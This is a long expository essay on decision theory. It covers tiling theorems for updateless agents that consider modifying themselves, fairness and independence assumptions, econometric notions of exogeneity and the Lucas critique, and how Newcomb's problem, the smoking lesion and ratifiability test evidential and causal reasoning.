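Demski and colleagues prove their tiling results for UDT and state fairness differently. Some of their agents' actions are self-modifications, and each has a pretend version that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also go through the motions without changing anything. A policy's effective policy replaces every self-modification with its pretend version and directly specifies the behavior that the modification would have caused. It acts the same way toward the outside world but never modifies itself.

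The Policy Fairness assumption is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. This almost immediately implies tiling for UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy in a single calculation. Instead of any policy that includes self-modification, the agent could choose the corresponding effective policy, which has the same expected utility. So no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than all the others.

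Policy Fairness is easier to satisfy than the independence assumption when the environment contains a good predictor, because it compares two conditional values, while the independence assumption compares a conditional value with an unconditional one. For example, a pennies predictor that foresees the agent's final move satisfies Policy Fairness, since playing heads earns 0 whether the agent always intended to play heads or modified itself to do so, but it does not satisfy the independence assumption.

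Policy Fairness excludes environments that respond to the policy as first written. In Newcomb's problem, consider a policy that lists "take one box" but also modifies the agent, before it reaches the boxes, so that it must take both. If the predictor reads only the listed choice, this policy is worth about $991,000. Its effective policy, which lists "take both boxes" from the start, is worth $11,000, so Policy Fairness fails and the agent has a good reason to modify itself. If the predictor instead foresees the final choice, both policies are worth $11,000 and the agent gains nothing by modifying itself.

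UDT needs only the weaker condition because it evaluates a modification by supposing that it makes that modification. Appel's maximizer needs the independence assumption because it evaluates a rival by feeding the rival's actions into the environment, without supposing that it takes those actions itself.

Demski and colleagues find their short proof unsatisfying because one calculation settles every choice in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. They want to respect what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, that a tiling result should allow for an agent that cannot predict exactly what its successor will do. UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, fits the principle better because it chooses its response to one observation at a time and is uncertain about how it will respond to others.

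But an agent that chooses one response at a time can fail to coordinate its choices. In the paper's example, someone offers the agent a red button and a green one, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and offers the buttons again. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. Suppose the agent believes that it will press red with probability 0.9 in either round, and that one press is no evidence about the other. Then it values green at $1 and red at $4.50, so it presses red. But modifying itself to press green now and in the other round is worth $10, so it prefers to do that.

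A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude cases like this. The paper's first attempt assumes that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in that policy also looks at least as good when considered separately. The paper criticizes this as a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

### Theorem 3, line by line

Their Theorem 3 derives the same conclusion from more detailed assumptions about how the agent reasons about itself. It involves two observations, 1 and 2. At observation 1, the agent could take a self-modifying action m, which forces it to take action b at observation 2. An assumption called Limited Self-Modification ensures that m changes only this one response and cannot force further modifications. The agent's actions at the two observations are A₁ and A₂, the pretend version of m is m′, and u is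 the utility the agent ends up with.

In the table, a stands for any action that is not a self-modification.

| Expected utility | Why the step holds |
|---|---|
| E[u given A₁ = m] | This is the value of the self-modification |
| = E[u given A₁ = m′ and A₂ = b] | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| ≤ the highest E[u given A₁ = a and A₂ = a′] over all pairs of actions a and a′ | m′ and b are one such pair |
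| ≤ the highest E[u given A₁ = a and A₂ = the second half of whatever pair I calculate to be best] | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| = the highest E[u given A₁ = a and A₂ = whatever I calculate to be best at that observation alone] | Action Coordination |
| = the highest E[u given A₁ = a] | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

Together, these steps imply that the self-modification is worth no more than the best ordinary action. (In the paper's proof, two of the assumptions have other names, "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and "Weak Action Coordination".) The assumptions that justify these steps are all formally conditions on the agent's own probabilities, but those probabilities are about different things.

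Fine-Grained Fairness requires the environment to treat an agent that really modifies itself exactly as it would treat one that only pretends to and then behaves the same way.

Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption that the agent trusts its own calculations. "Argmax" means picking the option with the highest value. This step of the proof moves from the particular pair of actions that the agent has found to be best to "whatever my calculation returns", and the agent is assumed to expect at least as much from the second as from the first. Appel's proof has a similar step from the specific action to "I take an action". Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. It comes close to violating the Vingean Principle, which they set out to respect. Because the assumption is an inequality,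 an agent that overrates its own calculations also satisfies it, and would not want to modify itself even if it should.

Action Coordination concerns both the agent and its situation. The agent must be certain that it gets the same answer for A₂ whether it considers that choice alone or as half of the best pair. With the two buttons, the answers differ because green belongs to the best pair but red looks better on its own. The proof fails at this step, and the modification is still better, at $10 versus $4.50.

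Knowledge of Decision Procedure is an assumption about the agent alone. The agent must be certain that it will take the action with the highest expected utility, but it doesn't have to know which action that is. Supposing that it chooses this way therefore adds nothing to its beliefs, so the last step of the proof can drop the supposition.

Unlike the independence assumption, none of the steps sets a conditional value equal to an unconditional one. But the last step assumes that the agent stays confident in its later choice when it supposes that A₁ = a, even if a is an action it would hardly ever take. Ordinary probability theory guarantees this if the agent assigns positive probability to a, but if the agent is certain that it won't take a, the conditional value is undefined and there is no guarantee.

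The paper lists other weaknesses. Theorem 3 allows only very simple modifications. According to the paper, this restriction can probably be relaxed a good deal, but theorems about learning agents will probably always need some limit, because an agent cannot observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in a finite time. The proof also uses expectations of expectations, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Logical induction can handle much of this, but it fits badly with UDT, which relies on early beliefs, because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

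### When one decision is evidence about another

Theorem 3 also limits what one of the agent's decisions can reveal about another. Suppose the agent must choose between X and Y now and make another choice later. X is worth 0.9 if the later choice is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while Y is worth 0.8 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad, so X is better by 0.1 in either case. But suppose choosing X is a sure sign that the later choice will be bad, and choosing Y is a sure sign that it will be good. UDT 1.0 then values X at 0.2 and Y at 0.8, so it chooses Y.

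The example comes from *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a note that relaxes the assumptions of Theorem 3. The note appears on the personal site of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics. Ed is probably Eduard Kapelko, since the site lists a paper on the same subject as Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025). The example's arithmetic is easy to check regardless of who wrote it.

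A modification that takes X and forces the good later choice would be worth 0.9, so this agent has a reason to modify itself even though its utility depends only on its actions. Fine-Grained Fairness can hold here, so the problem comes from the agent's beliefs about itself. The note addresses this by requiring that learning one of the agent's decisions not change the probabilities of the other. This is a further independence assumption, between two actions rather than between an action and its utility.

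The requirement is stricter than necessary. In another of the note's examples, the better action makes the less favorable case moderately more likely but still has the higher value, 0.83 compared with 0.66. The note also shows that small failures of Faith in Joint Argmax have limited effects. If the agent's estimate of its own calculation is 0.01 too low, a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most 0.01.

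### Do the assumptions presuppose the conclusion?

A skeptic could object that these theorems assume most of what they prove. Policy Fairness is the assumption that a self-modification is never worth more than behaving in the same way without it. Theorem 1, the result for UDT 1.1, is that the agent will not strictly prefer to modify itself, and it follows from Policy Fairness in only a few lines.

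Demski and colleagues reply that any tiling theorem needs some fairness assumption, because otherwise the environment could punish tiling. For example, if an environment gives a large reward to any agent that has rewritten its own code, every agent that cares about the reward and understands the rule will rewrite itself, whatever its design. A theorem that covered this environment would therefore be false. Appel takes a similar view of environments that punish the predicted act. A better design cannot remove the problem, because the agent has a real incentive to change.

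*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) starts from a comparable premise, which it calls modification independence, that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about how the environment will respond depend on its modifications. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) makes the same assumption for agents that choose imperfectly. The 2016 paper also mentions an easy way to stop dangerous modifications, a utility function that punishes every modification. The agent would then keep its design, but it would also reject harmless improvements, such as faster code that behaves the same way. Modification independence rules out both this penalty and the bonus for rewriting, so it is not simply a premise chosen to favor tiling.

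The reply is convincing as a case for having some fairness condition, but it doesn't say which one. In *Coherent Care*, an essay from 2026, Demski builds a fairly permissive one into the definition of a decision problem. A decision problem there is a function that takes in a decision procedure and returns a world. It may consult the procedure about as many situations as it likes, but it may not read the procedure's source code. This prevents an environment from punishing an agent for being written in C++, but allows one to run the agent in advance and punish whatever it chooses. The pennies predictor is therefore allowed, and the independence assumption can fail in a problem that counts as fair by this definition. (Demski separately asks that the agent's beliefs be calibrated, or match the real frequencies.)

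The reply also doesn't defend the assumptions about self-belief. An environment that punishes tiling shows why Fine-Grained Fairness is needed, but gives no reason to think an agent will have Faith in Joint Argmax. The skeptic's objection is stronger here, since an agent that expects its own calculations to return the best available result already largely trusts itself. Theorem 3 still adds something by showing that this confidence is not enough when the agent's separate decisions need coordinating.

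Demski's next tiling paper, *Communication & Trust*, changes how the theory represents self-modification. Working notes that Demski posted in 2025 say the paper grew out of Scott Garrabrant's suggestion about communication between instances of UDT. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski calls it an incremental improvement. The earlier paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions whose effects are known with certainty. The newer one gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation, so even an ordinary action such as taking a box might change how the agent makes its later choices.

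## Deciding which kind of exogeneity is needed

The tiling proofs rely on an agent's estimates for actions it may almost never take, because the agent uses those estimates to decide who should choose from now on. An estimate can satisfy the independence assumption today and still be useless for that decision. Suppose an agent plays poker and bluffs on 10% of its hands, which it picks by rolling a ten-sided die. A bluff wins $100 if the opponents fold and loses $50 if one of them calls. The opponents can't see the die, but they track how often the agent bluffs, and they call with a probability of 20% plus that frequency. They now call 30% of the time, so a bluff is worth 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $50 = $55.

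If the agent learns that it will bluff on the next hand, its estimate of the chance that anyone will call doesn't change, so the independence assumption holds exactly. But if the agent concludes that it should bluff on half its hands, its opponents will start calling 70% of the time, and each bluff will lose $5 on average. The $55 was therefore the right value for one more bluff, but not for a habit of bluffing. Econometricians have separate names for these two kinds of reliability.

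### Weak, strong and super exogeneity

In *Exogeneity*, Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979) proposed calling a variable exogenous only "for a given purpose", when a statistician can treat it as given without losing relevant information. In the 1983 *Econometrica* version, they gave different conditions for estimating a relationship, forecasting with it, and predicting what will happen after a policy change.

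One small market can illustrate all of these. Pollock, in *Weak Exogeneity*, uses the cobweb model, in which farmers decide how much to grow by looking at last season's price, and the price then depends on how much they bring to market:

price now = β × quantity now + ε

quantity now = π × last season's price + ν

Price and quantity are logarithms measured from their averages, and ε and ν are unrelated disturbances. If β is −0.5, a harvest 10% above normal lowers the price by about 5%.

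Weak exogeneity is the condition for estimating β. We can always split the joint distribution of price and quantity into the distribution of quantity and the distribution of price given quantity. Quantity is weakly exogenous for β if β depends only on the parameters of the second distribution, and if the values those parameters can take don't depend on the parameters of the first. A statistician can then estimate β from the price equation and ignore how farmers decide. Pollock shows that weak exogeneity is easy to lose. If we assume that the market's swings die out over time, β × π has to lie between −1 and 1. Anyone who knows that π is 1.5 then knows that β lies between −2/3 and 2/3, so the farmers' equation contains information about β and quantity is no longer weakly exogenous. The farmers and buyers behave just as before, so weak exogeneity is a condition for using data efficiently.

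Strong exogeneity also requires that past prices do not help to predict quantity, which in this market means π = 0. This matters for forecasting several seasons ahead. With π = 1, a price 10% above normal this year leads to a harvest 10% above normal next year, which then brings the price to about 5% below normal. A forecaster who assumes a path for harvests and calculates prices from it will miss this feedback.

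Super exogeneity is weak exogeneity plus the requirement that the outcome equation stay the same when the other equation changes. Suppose the government guarantees farmers part of their price, and π falls from 1 to 0.3. Quantity is super exogenous for β, with respect to this policy, if buyers go on responding with β = −0.5. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, write the extra requirement as

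∂φ₁/∂φ₂ = 0,

where φ₁ stands for the parameters of the outcome given the action and φ₂ for the parameters that govern the action. They add that no relationship survives every possible change, so a claim of super exogeneity has to specify a class of interventions. The claim does not require strong exogeneity. The cobweb market can keep its β through a change of policy even though farmers respond to past prices.

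For the poker player, the action is bluffing and the outcome is what a bluff earns. The player's records are good enough to estimate the $55, but bluffing is not super exogenous with respect to changes in how often the agent bluffs. Strong exogeneity fails for any agent that learns from its results, because its later actions depend on its earlier payoffs. Such an agent can still choose well, but it can't treat its future actions as fixed when it forecasts.

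### Pearl's objection

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, objects that the definitions refer to probability distributions, which do not determine what would happen if someone intervened. In the hospital survey, for example, we can split the data into the share of people who went to hospital and the average health of each group, and these can vary independently of each other. Hospital stays are therefore weakly exogenous for the gap of 0.72 between the groups' scores. But they are not weakly exogenous for the effect of hospital on health, which the data do not determine. To apply the definition correctly, an analyst must already know that the gap and the effect are different.

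Pearl gives an example with two yes-or-no variables, x and y. If we describe their joint distribution by the probabilities of the four combinations of values, every parameter in the distribution of y given x also appears in the distribution of x, so x can never be exogenous. If we describe it by the probability of x and the two conditional probabilities of y, the two distributions share no parameters, so x is always exogenous. But whether we may ignore how x came about surely can't depend on notation. The example counts most against the definition Pearl quotes from a popular textbook, which considers only whether the same parameters appear in both distributions. It counts less against the definition by Engle et al., which depends on whether some suitable description exists and is tied to a parameter of interest.

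Before writing the book *Causality* (2000), Pearl asked many econometricians how to tell from a fully specified model whether a variable is super exogenous. Some answered that the concept no longer mattered, and others that it was very important but would take volumes to explain. The book's chapter *Causality and Structural Models in Social Science and Economics* has the related complaint that most people no longer read structural equations as carriers of causal information, as their inventors did. Pearl's proposal is to define super exogeneity by the equation

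P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x),

where do(x) means that someone sets x from outside and leaves everything else alone. If we replace the probabilities with average utility, this becomes the independence assumption, because U(a) already describes setting the action to a from outside. Pearl is writing about economic models here, not about agents that predict themselves, and doesn't make this translation.

The poker game suggests that Pearl's equation captures less than super exogeneity was meant to. The equation holds whether the agent bluffs on 10% of its hands, when both sides equal $55, or on 50%, when both sides equal −$5. Pearl could reply that the model should include the bluffing rate as a variable with its own effect on the opponents, and that the agent should ask what happens if it sets that variable to 50%. That is right, but it only works if whoever builds the model knows that the opponents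 keep count of the agent's bluffs.

### What a deliberating agent needs

Deliberation changes how likely an agent is to take each action. An agent may start out giving each of two options a probability of 1/2 and end up nearly certain that it will take one of them. If it is choosing a policy, the actual frequency of its actions changes too. Weak exogeneity is enough for an onlooker who wants to know what the agent usually earns. But the agent needs estimates that stay accurate after its decision changes its behavior, so it needs super exogeneity with respect to the changes its decision would make.

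Robert Lucas made the corresponding point about governments in 1976, in an argument now called the Lucas critique. Suppose output rises above normal only when the money supply grows faster than people expected:

output = money growth − expected money growth,

all in percentage points. For years money grows by about 2%, and people expect 2%. A statistician finds that each extra point of money growth comes with an extra point of output, and the relationship forecasts well. The government then raises money growth to 5% for good, hoping for three extra points of output. People come to expect 5%, and output returns to normal.

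In Hendry and Santos's general form, if the expected part of an action has effect e and the unexpected part has effect s, regressing on the action gives a slope of s and an intercept of (e − s) × the expected action. Unless e equals s, the intercept changes whenever people's expectations change. They mention two other ways super exogeneity can fail: the measured slope may drift while the true effect stays constant, or the true effect may change with the policy.

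According to Sargent (2008), Lucas rejected the older methods because they assumed the public followed decision rules that were not best responses to the government's policy. The poker player makes this mistake if it plans to bluff on half its hands but assumes its opponents will call as if it bluffed on a tenth of them.

Newcomb's problem shows why the class of changes has to be part of the question. Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. If the agent changes its policy before the predictor studies it, the opaque box is still 99% likely to be full given that the agent takes only that box. If something jogs the agent's arm after the prediction, the 99% figure no longer holds, because the contents depend on a prediction about the undisturbed agent. The unconditional probability that the box is full rises with the agent's probability of taking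 only that box, but a jogged arm doesn't change it.

So EDT's value still holds after changes that the predictor foresees, while CDT's holds after unforeseen ones. A defender of CDT would say that the prediction has already been made, so the agent can now make only unforeseen changes. A defender of EDT would answer that a good predictor has foreseen the whole deliberation, including any late change of mind. Pearl's equation and the definition of super exogeneity can't settle this disagreement, because to apply either one we must first say what kind of change a decision is.

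### Jeffrey's requirement of rigidity

Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form, later tried to answer that question in terms of the agent's own beliefs. Jeffrey's *Decision* requires that in a genuine decision problem the probabilities of outcomes given each act stay constant while the probabilities of the acts change, a condition he calls rigidity. A note extends the condition to any two random variables, so that the distribution of Y given X must stay constant as the distribution of X varies. This is very close to how Hendry and Santos describe super exogeneity, although Jeffrey does not mention exogeneity and they do not mention deliberation. The comparison is imperfect because Jeffrey has in mind one person's opinions over a few minutes, while Lucas was concerned with what a whole population does over years.

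Jeffrey wanted a way to tell causes from effects. If a cause makes its effect more probable, the effect also makes the cause more probable, so we can't tell which is which from a single set of probabilities. But as the agent becomes more confident of the cause, the probability of the effect given the cause stays the same, while the probability of the cause given the effect must change.

Jeffrey imagines the agent's choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem as two independent draws from an urn of tickets marked "one box" or "both boxes" in an unknown proportion. At first every proportion is equally likely. As the agent deliberates, it grows more confident that most tickets are marked "both boxes". We can use Jeffrey's formulas to work out what each choice is worth at each stage of deliberation.

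| Probability of taking both boxes | Value given one box | Value given both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $666,667 | $334,333 |
| 0.9 | $181,818 | $91,909 |
| 0.99 | $19,802 | $10,901 |
| 0.999 | $1,998 | $1,999 |

The conditional values collapse as the agent's confidence grows, and in the last row the ranking reverses. An agent that knows what is in the urn learns nothing more about the predictor's ticket from its own ticket. The probability of a full box stays rigid given the urn's contents, but not given the act. Jeffrey concludes that this agent isn't deciding anything, only finding out what it was already disposed to do.

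Jeffrey also thinks that the usual telling of Newcomb's problem specifies too much. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time given either choice, and also 99% of the time given either prediction. The agent must then assign probability 1/2 to each choice, so it can't make up its mind without contradicting the story. For example, if it becomes 99% sure that it will take one box, and the accuracy given each choice stays at 99%, then a prediction of "both boxes" is right only half the time.

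This is a good reason to state the problem carefully, but a weaker reason to dismiss it. Jeffrey accepts that if the predictor's accuracy stayed perfect throughout the deliberation, taking one box would look better right up to the moment of choice, but he finds that premise "very hard to swallow as a real possibility". The premise is probably implausible for a human chooser, but it is easy to satisfy for a computer program, because a predictor that runs an exact copy will match the agent's choice however the agent's confidence changes during deliberation. Rigidity then holds and the independence assumption fails.

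### Advising a policymaker who has already optimized

Macroeconomists had similar trouble fitting a decision into a model that already predicts it. Christopher Sims recalls in *Monetary Policy Models* that many economists, maybe most, took the Lucas critique to mean that month-to-month monetary policymaking was trivial or irrelevant. They thought economists should recommend only rules, which the public would understand and adapt to.

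Sims argued against this in 1982. Governments seldom adopt a new rule permanently. They usually choose each month's action within a pattern that the public learned long ago, and a statistical model of that pattern can forecast the effects of different actions. The public also expects policy to change from time to time, so even a new rule is less of a break than Lucas supposed. In the poker game, Sims's policymaker is deciding how to play the next hand, while Lucas's is deciding how often to bluff in general.

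Thomas Sargent replied in *Autoregressions, expectations, and advice* (Sargent, 1984) that the scope for advice depends on how a model treats the government's past behavior. If the model assumes that the government, like everyone else, was already choosing optimally when the data were generated, an economist has no better action to recommend. Advice makes sense only if past policy was arbitrary or mistaken. Lucas's followers usually assume that the public optimized all along, while the government followed some arbitrary rule until an economist arrived with a better one. This leaves room for advice but doesn't explain why the government behaved as it did.

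An agent that studies its own record faces the same choice, though none of these economists was writing about such agents. If it assumes that it has always chosen optimally, it will find nothing to improve. If it assumes that its past choices were arbitrary, it can learn from them, but it gives up the belief in its own good judgment that the tiling proofs depend on.

*Are forecasting models usable for policy analysis?* (Sims, 1986) answers yes. Any model used for decisions needs some identifying assumptions, which pick out the movements in policy whose effects can be measured from the data. Sims grants that all such assumptions are doubtful, but argues that the doubt can at least be measured with his preferred models, vector autoregressions, which forecast several variables from the past values of all of them. His answer to Sargent's dilemma is that a policymaker can optimize and still look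 partly random to the public, which doesn't see all the information and political pressure behind each choice. Advice can be among these unseen causes. An agent halfway through deliberating sees its own action in a similar way to how the public sees policy.

Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon used the argument against Lucas's side in 1984. They argued that a public with rational expectations must already give some probability to each rule the government might adopt. A change of rule is then one value of a random variable that people had allowed for, and economists should model it like any other variable. If economists instead treat it as a change in something people took to be fixed, they assume that people have rational expectations about everything except the event under study.

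LeRoy later added that if other variables determine x, the question of what would happen if x changed is well posed only if every way of changing x has the same effect. Otherwise, it has no definite answer until we specify what changed x. In Newcomb's problem, "What if I took one box?" is not well posed, because the answer depends on why the agent took one box. If the agent did so because it had a different way of deciding, the box would probably be full. If its hand slipped, the box would hold whatever it already held.

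In Sargent's 2008 address, people who learn from experience can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone forecasts common events correctly but may be wrong about rare ones. A government can then keep basing policy on a wrong model because it fits the historical data, even though choosing policy well depends on what would happen under policies the government never tries. An agent has the same problem if its values are accurate for its usual actions but poor for the rest.

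### Common causes and selection on gains

To check whether its estimates will still hold if its behavior changes, an agent can start by looking for a hidden common cause. Suppose an agent trades on a price feed that is stale on 10% of days, and the agent can't tell which. Stale prices look like bargains, so it trades on 80% of stale days and only 20% of fresh ones. A trade earns 10 on a fresh day and loses 20 on a stale one. Before it knows whether it will trade, the agent values trading at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. But 31% of the days on which it trades are stale, so the value of a trade, given that the agent makes it, is only about 0.8. The standard example in philosophy, a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, has the same structure.

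If the agent adopted a rule of trading every day, it would earn 7 a day on average, because its rule has no effect on the feed. Here the unconditional value still holds after the policy changes, but the conditional value doesn't. The reverse is true in Newcomb's problem when the predictor foresees the policy.

Dependence can also arise because the agent chooses well. In 1951 the economist Andrew Roy described a village where people either hunt or fish, whichever pays them better. The average hunter's earnings overstate what a fisherman would make by hunting, because the hunters are mostly people who are good at it. Economists call this the Roy model. Men who volunteered for Vietnam because they expected to gain by it are another example.

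Suppose an agent can choose between two jobs, each of which pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, independently of the other. Tomorrow the agent will look up both wages and take the better job, tossing a coin if they are equal. Today it values the first job at 5, but conditional on taking that job, the value is 7.5, because it will mostly take the job when the wage is 10. The independence assumption therefore fails, but in a direction that Appel's proof allows, since learning that the agent chose the job raises the job's expected wage. But if the agent later sees in its records that the first job paid 7.5 on average, and decides to take that job every time without checking the wages, it will earn only 5 on average.

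### When the prediction changes the act

The trading agent's choice does not affect its feed, and its choice of job does not affect the wages. In simultaneous systems, influence runs both ways. White and Pettenuzzo (2010), in *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, study a public and a policymaker who respond to each other. Leaving out the influence of the past, their equations have the form

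Y = bZ + v and Z = cY + w,

where Y is what the public does, Z is the policy, and v and w are shocks. Solving them together gives

Y = (v + bw) / (1 − bc).

The policymaker's coefficient c now appears in the public's behavior, so a new policy changes the pattern that the policymaker was relying on. If b = 0, so that the public responds only to past policy, Y equals v and the problem disappears. White and Pettenuzzo call this condition recursivity and offer it as an alternative to super exogeneity. They find it plausible because it allows the public not to know how the policymaker responds. A predictor that holds a copy of the agent, however, does know how the agent responds.

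An agent's own predictions can have the same effect without anyone else being involved. Demski imagines an offer of $100 minus the degree to which the agent expected its action before taking it. Suppose expectation is measured in percentage points and the agent can go left or right. If it expects to go left with probability 70%, left pays $30 and right pays $70, so it prefers right. If it then becomes nearly certain that it will go right, left pays more. The agent therefore cannot stay certain of either action, and the only stable expectation is 50%, where both actions pay $50. Demski uses the offer to show that we cannot require an agent always to know what it will do.

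The independence assumption still holds here. Once the agent's prior expectation is fixed, so are the payoffs, and learning which way the agent goes reveals nothing more about them. But rigidity fails, because the value of going left falls from $100 to $0 as the agent's expectation of going left rises from 0 to 100%. An agent that checked only the covariance would miss this failure.

Social scientists studied a public version of this problem in 1954. Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster can publish a correct election forecast if voters react to it, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked the same about forecasts of prices and other social events. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if the published forecast were 50%, and loses half a point for every point the forecast is above 50%. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 55% and the forecast is wrong. But a forecast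 of 56.7% would be correct, because the candidate would then get 56.7%.

Both papers show that a correct forecast of this kind exists if the reaction is continuous and the outcome stays within fixed limits. A vote share, for example, can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so if it varies continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several quantities at once. Without continuity, a correct forecast may not exist. If the candidate's supporters stay at home whenever the forecast is above 50%, so that the result is 45% after such a forecast and 55% after any other, no published forecast is correct.

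An agent that always takes the better-paying action reacts with such a jump. In Demski's offer, it goes left when it expects left with a probability below 50% and right when that probability is above 50%. Its expectation can be correct only if it is exactly 50% and the agent then goes left half the time, though it has no reason to prefer that mixture to any other. A $20 bonus for going left moves the point of indifference to 60%, where both actions pay $60, and the agent would then have to go left exactly 60% of the time for its expectation to be correct. If the agent's probability of going left instead fell smoothly as its expectation of going left rose, it would meet the continuity condition and a correct forecast would exist.

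An agent can correctly predict its act and still be wrong about the utility it will get. In Demski's offer, the agent at 50% expects $50 and gets $50, because the payment depends on its earlier expectation. But in matching pennies, a CDT agent can be equally accurate about how often it plays heads and still misjudge its winnings, because the predictor responds to the act itself.

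## Using self-knowledge to remove the dependence

The trading agent from the last section learns something about its price feed from its own decision to trade, because it can't tell stale days from fresh ones. If it could, it would learn nothing new from the decision. This suggests that an agent can make the independence assumption true by finding out what is driving its choice and adding that to what it knows.

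### The smoking lesion

Philosophers usually discuss this idea with a fictional medical case in which smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. The lesion lowers utility by 100 units, and smoking raises it by 10.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
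|---|---|---|
| Probability of the lesion given the act | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| E[U(a) given A = a] | −70 | −20 |
| E[U(a)] | −40 | −50 |

EDT uses the middle row and recommends abstaining, although abstaining has no effect on the lesion. CDT uses the bottom row and recommends smoking. The independence assumption fails for both acts, because the agent lowers its estimate of U(smoke) by 30 when it learns that it will smoke, and raises its estimate of U(abstain) by 30 when it learns that it will abstain.

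Now suppose the lesion affects behavior only by producing an urge to smoke, and the agent can feel whether it has the urge. Say 90% of people with the lesion have the urge, along with 10% of people without it. To match the earlier figures, the smoking rate must be 87.5% among people with the urge and 12.5% among people without it.

| | Probability of the lesion | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
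|---|---|---|---|
| Agent feels the urge | 0.9 | −80 | −90 |
| Agent feels no urge | 0.1 | 0 | −10 |

Smoking is now better by 10 whether or not the agent feels the urge, so EDT and CDT agree. The probability of the lesion is the same for both acts in each row, because among people with the urge, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who don't. The urge is evidence of the lesion, but the agent already has that evidence when it chooses.

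Economists do the same thing when they control for a confounder. In the hospital survey, a researcher with good data on prior illness could compare patients with equally ill people who stayed at home. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) argues that sophisticated versions of EDT in effect control for confounders, even if their defenders don't describe it that way. Instead of observing the lesion itself, the agent can condition on anything that lies on the only path from the lesion to the act, such as the urge.

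Controlling for a confounder also requires the treatment to vary among people with the same value of the confounder. If every seriously ill person went to hospital, the researcher would have no seriously ill people outside hospital to compare them with. Economists call this requirement overlap. The smoking example satisfies it because one in eight people with the urge abstains. But an agent that knew everything that determined its choice would know the choice, and then it couldn't condition on doing anything else. So the agent needs to know enough about itself to remove the correlation while staying uncertain about what it will do.

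### Eells's tickle defense

Some common causes don't produce an urge that the agent can feel, but Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has an equally good signal of the cause. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calls a reliable signal of the underlying state a "tickle" and explains that Eells relied on "metatickles", which are facts about the agent's own beliefs and desires.

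Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person choose an act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best. A rational person who has finished deliberating knows what those beliefs and desires are, so the act gives them no further evidence about the common cause, and its conditional and unconditional values are equal. In Newcomb's problem, whatever the predictor noticed about the agent must also influence the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. An EDT agent that knows them should therefore take both boxes.

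Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation might never reach this point. Suppose the agent becomes more confident that it will take an act whenever that act currently has the higher conditional value. Suppose also, as Eells and Jeffrey seemed to hold, that the correlation between act and prediction fades as the agent becomes certain of its choice. Taking one box has the higher conditional value as long as the probability of a full box is over 0.001 higher given that choice than given taking both, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000.

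As an invented example, let x be the agent's probability of taking both boxes, and let the gap between the two conditional probabilities of a full box be 4x(1 − x). The gap is 1 when the agent is undecided and 0 when it is certain. An agent that starts at x = 0.5 leans toward taking one box, so x falls. When x reaches about 0.00025, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts are tied. If x fell further, taking both boxes would look better and x would rise again. The agent therefore stays almost certain of taking one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". It ends up certain of taking both boxes only if it starts with x above 0.99975.

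Eells replied with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to reach a decision. Huttegger thinks this is a new decision theory, since EDT does not include a preference for deciding quickly. Huttegger instead drops the link between the correlation and certainty. An agent can learn about its inclinations while it is still undecided, so the gap might shrink throughout deliberation, whatever x is. In Huttegger's simplest model, x may fall at first, but it rises once the gap is below 0.001, and the agent ends up certain of taking both boxes from almost any starting point. Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT then conflict only if the agent expects not to be fully effective, but does not claim that this reconciles the two theories in every case.

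This repairs Eells's argument, but only by assuming that introspection removes the correlation. Whether it does depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor studied the agent's inclinations yesterday, the agent may be able to discover the same inclinations today. But *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) describes a predictor whose accuracy given each act stays the same throughout deliberation, like the exact copy in the last section. The copy introspects too, so the agent can't remove the correlation by introspecting.

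At the other extreme, a predictor can have an excellent record without creating any dependence. Fusco quotes Robert Stalnaker recalling that when he first heard about Newcomb's problem, he thought a predictor could be right 90% of the time because almost everyone would take both boxes. Such a predictor always makes the same guess, so the agent's act is no evidence about the contents of the box, and the independence assumption holds without any introspection.

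### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey tried a different approach, which asks the agent to suppose that it has already decided. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* separates the two proposals by how much they change EDT. The tickle defense leaves the theory as it is, while Jeffrey's proposal is a conservative revision. A decision is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has made it, carrying it out is worth at least as much as doing anything else:

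E[U(a) | the agent has decided on a] ≥ E[U(b) | the agent has decided on a], for every b.

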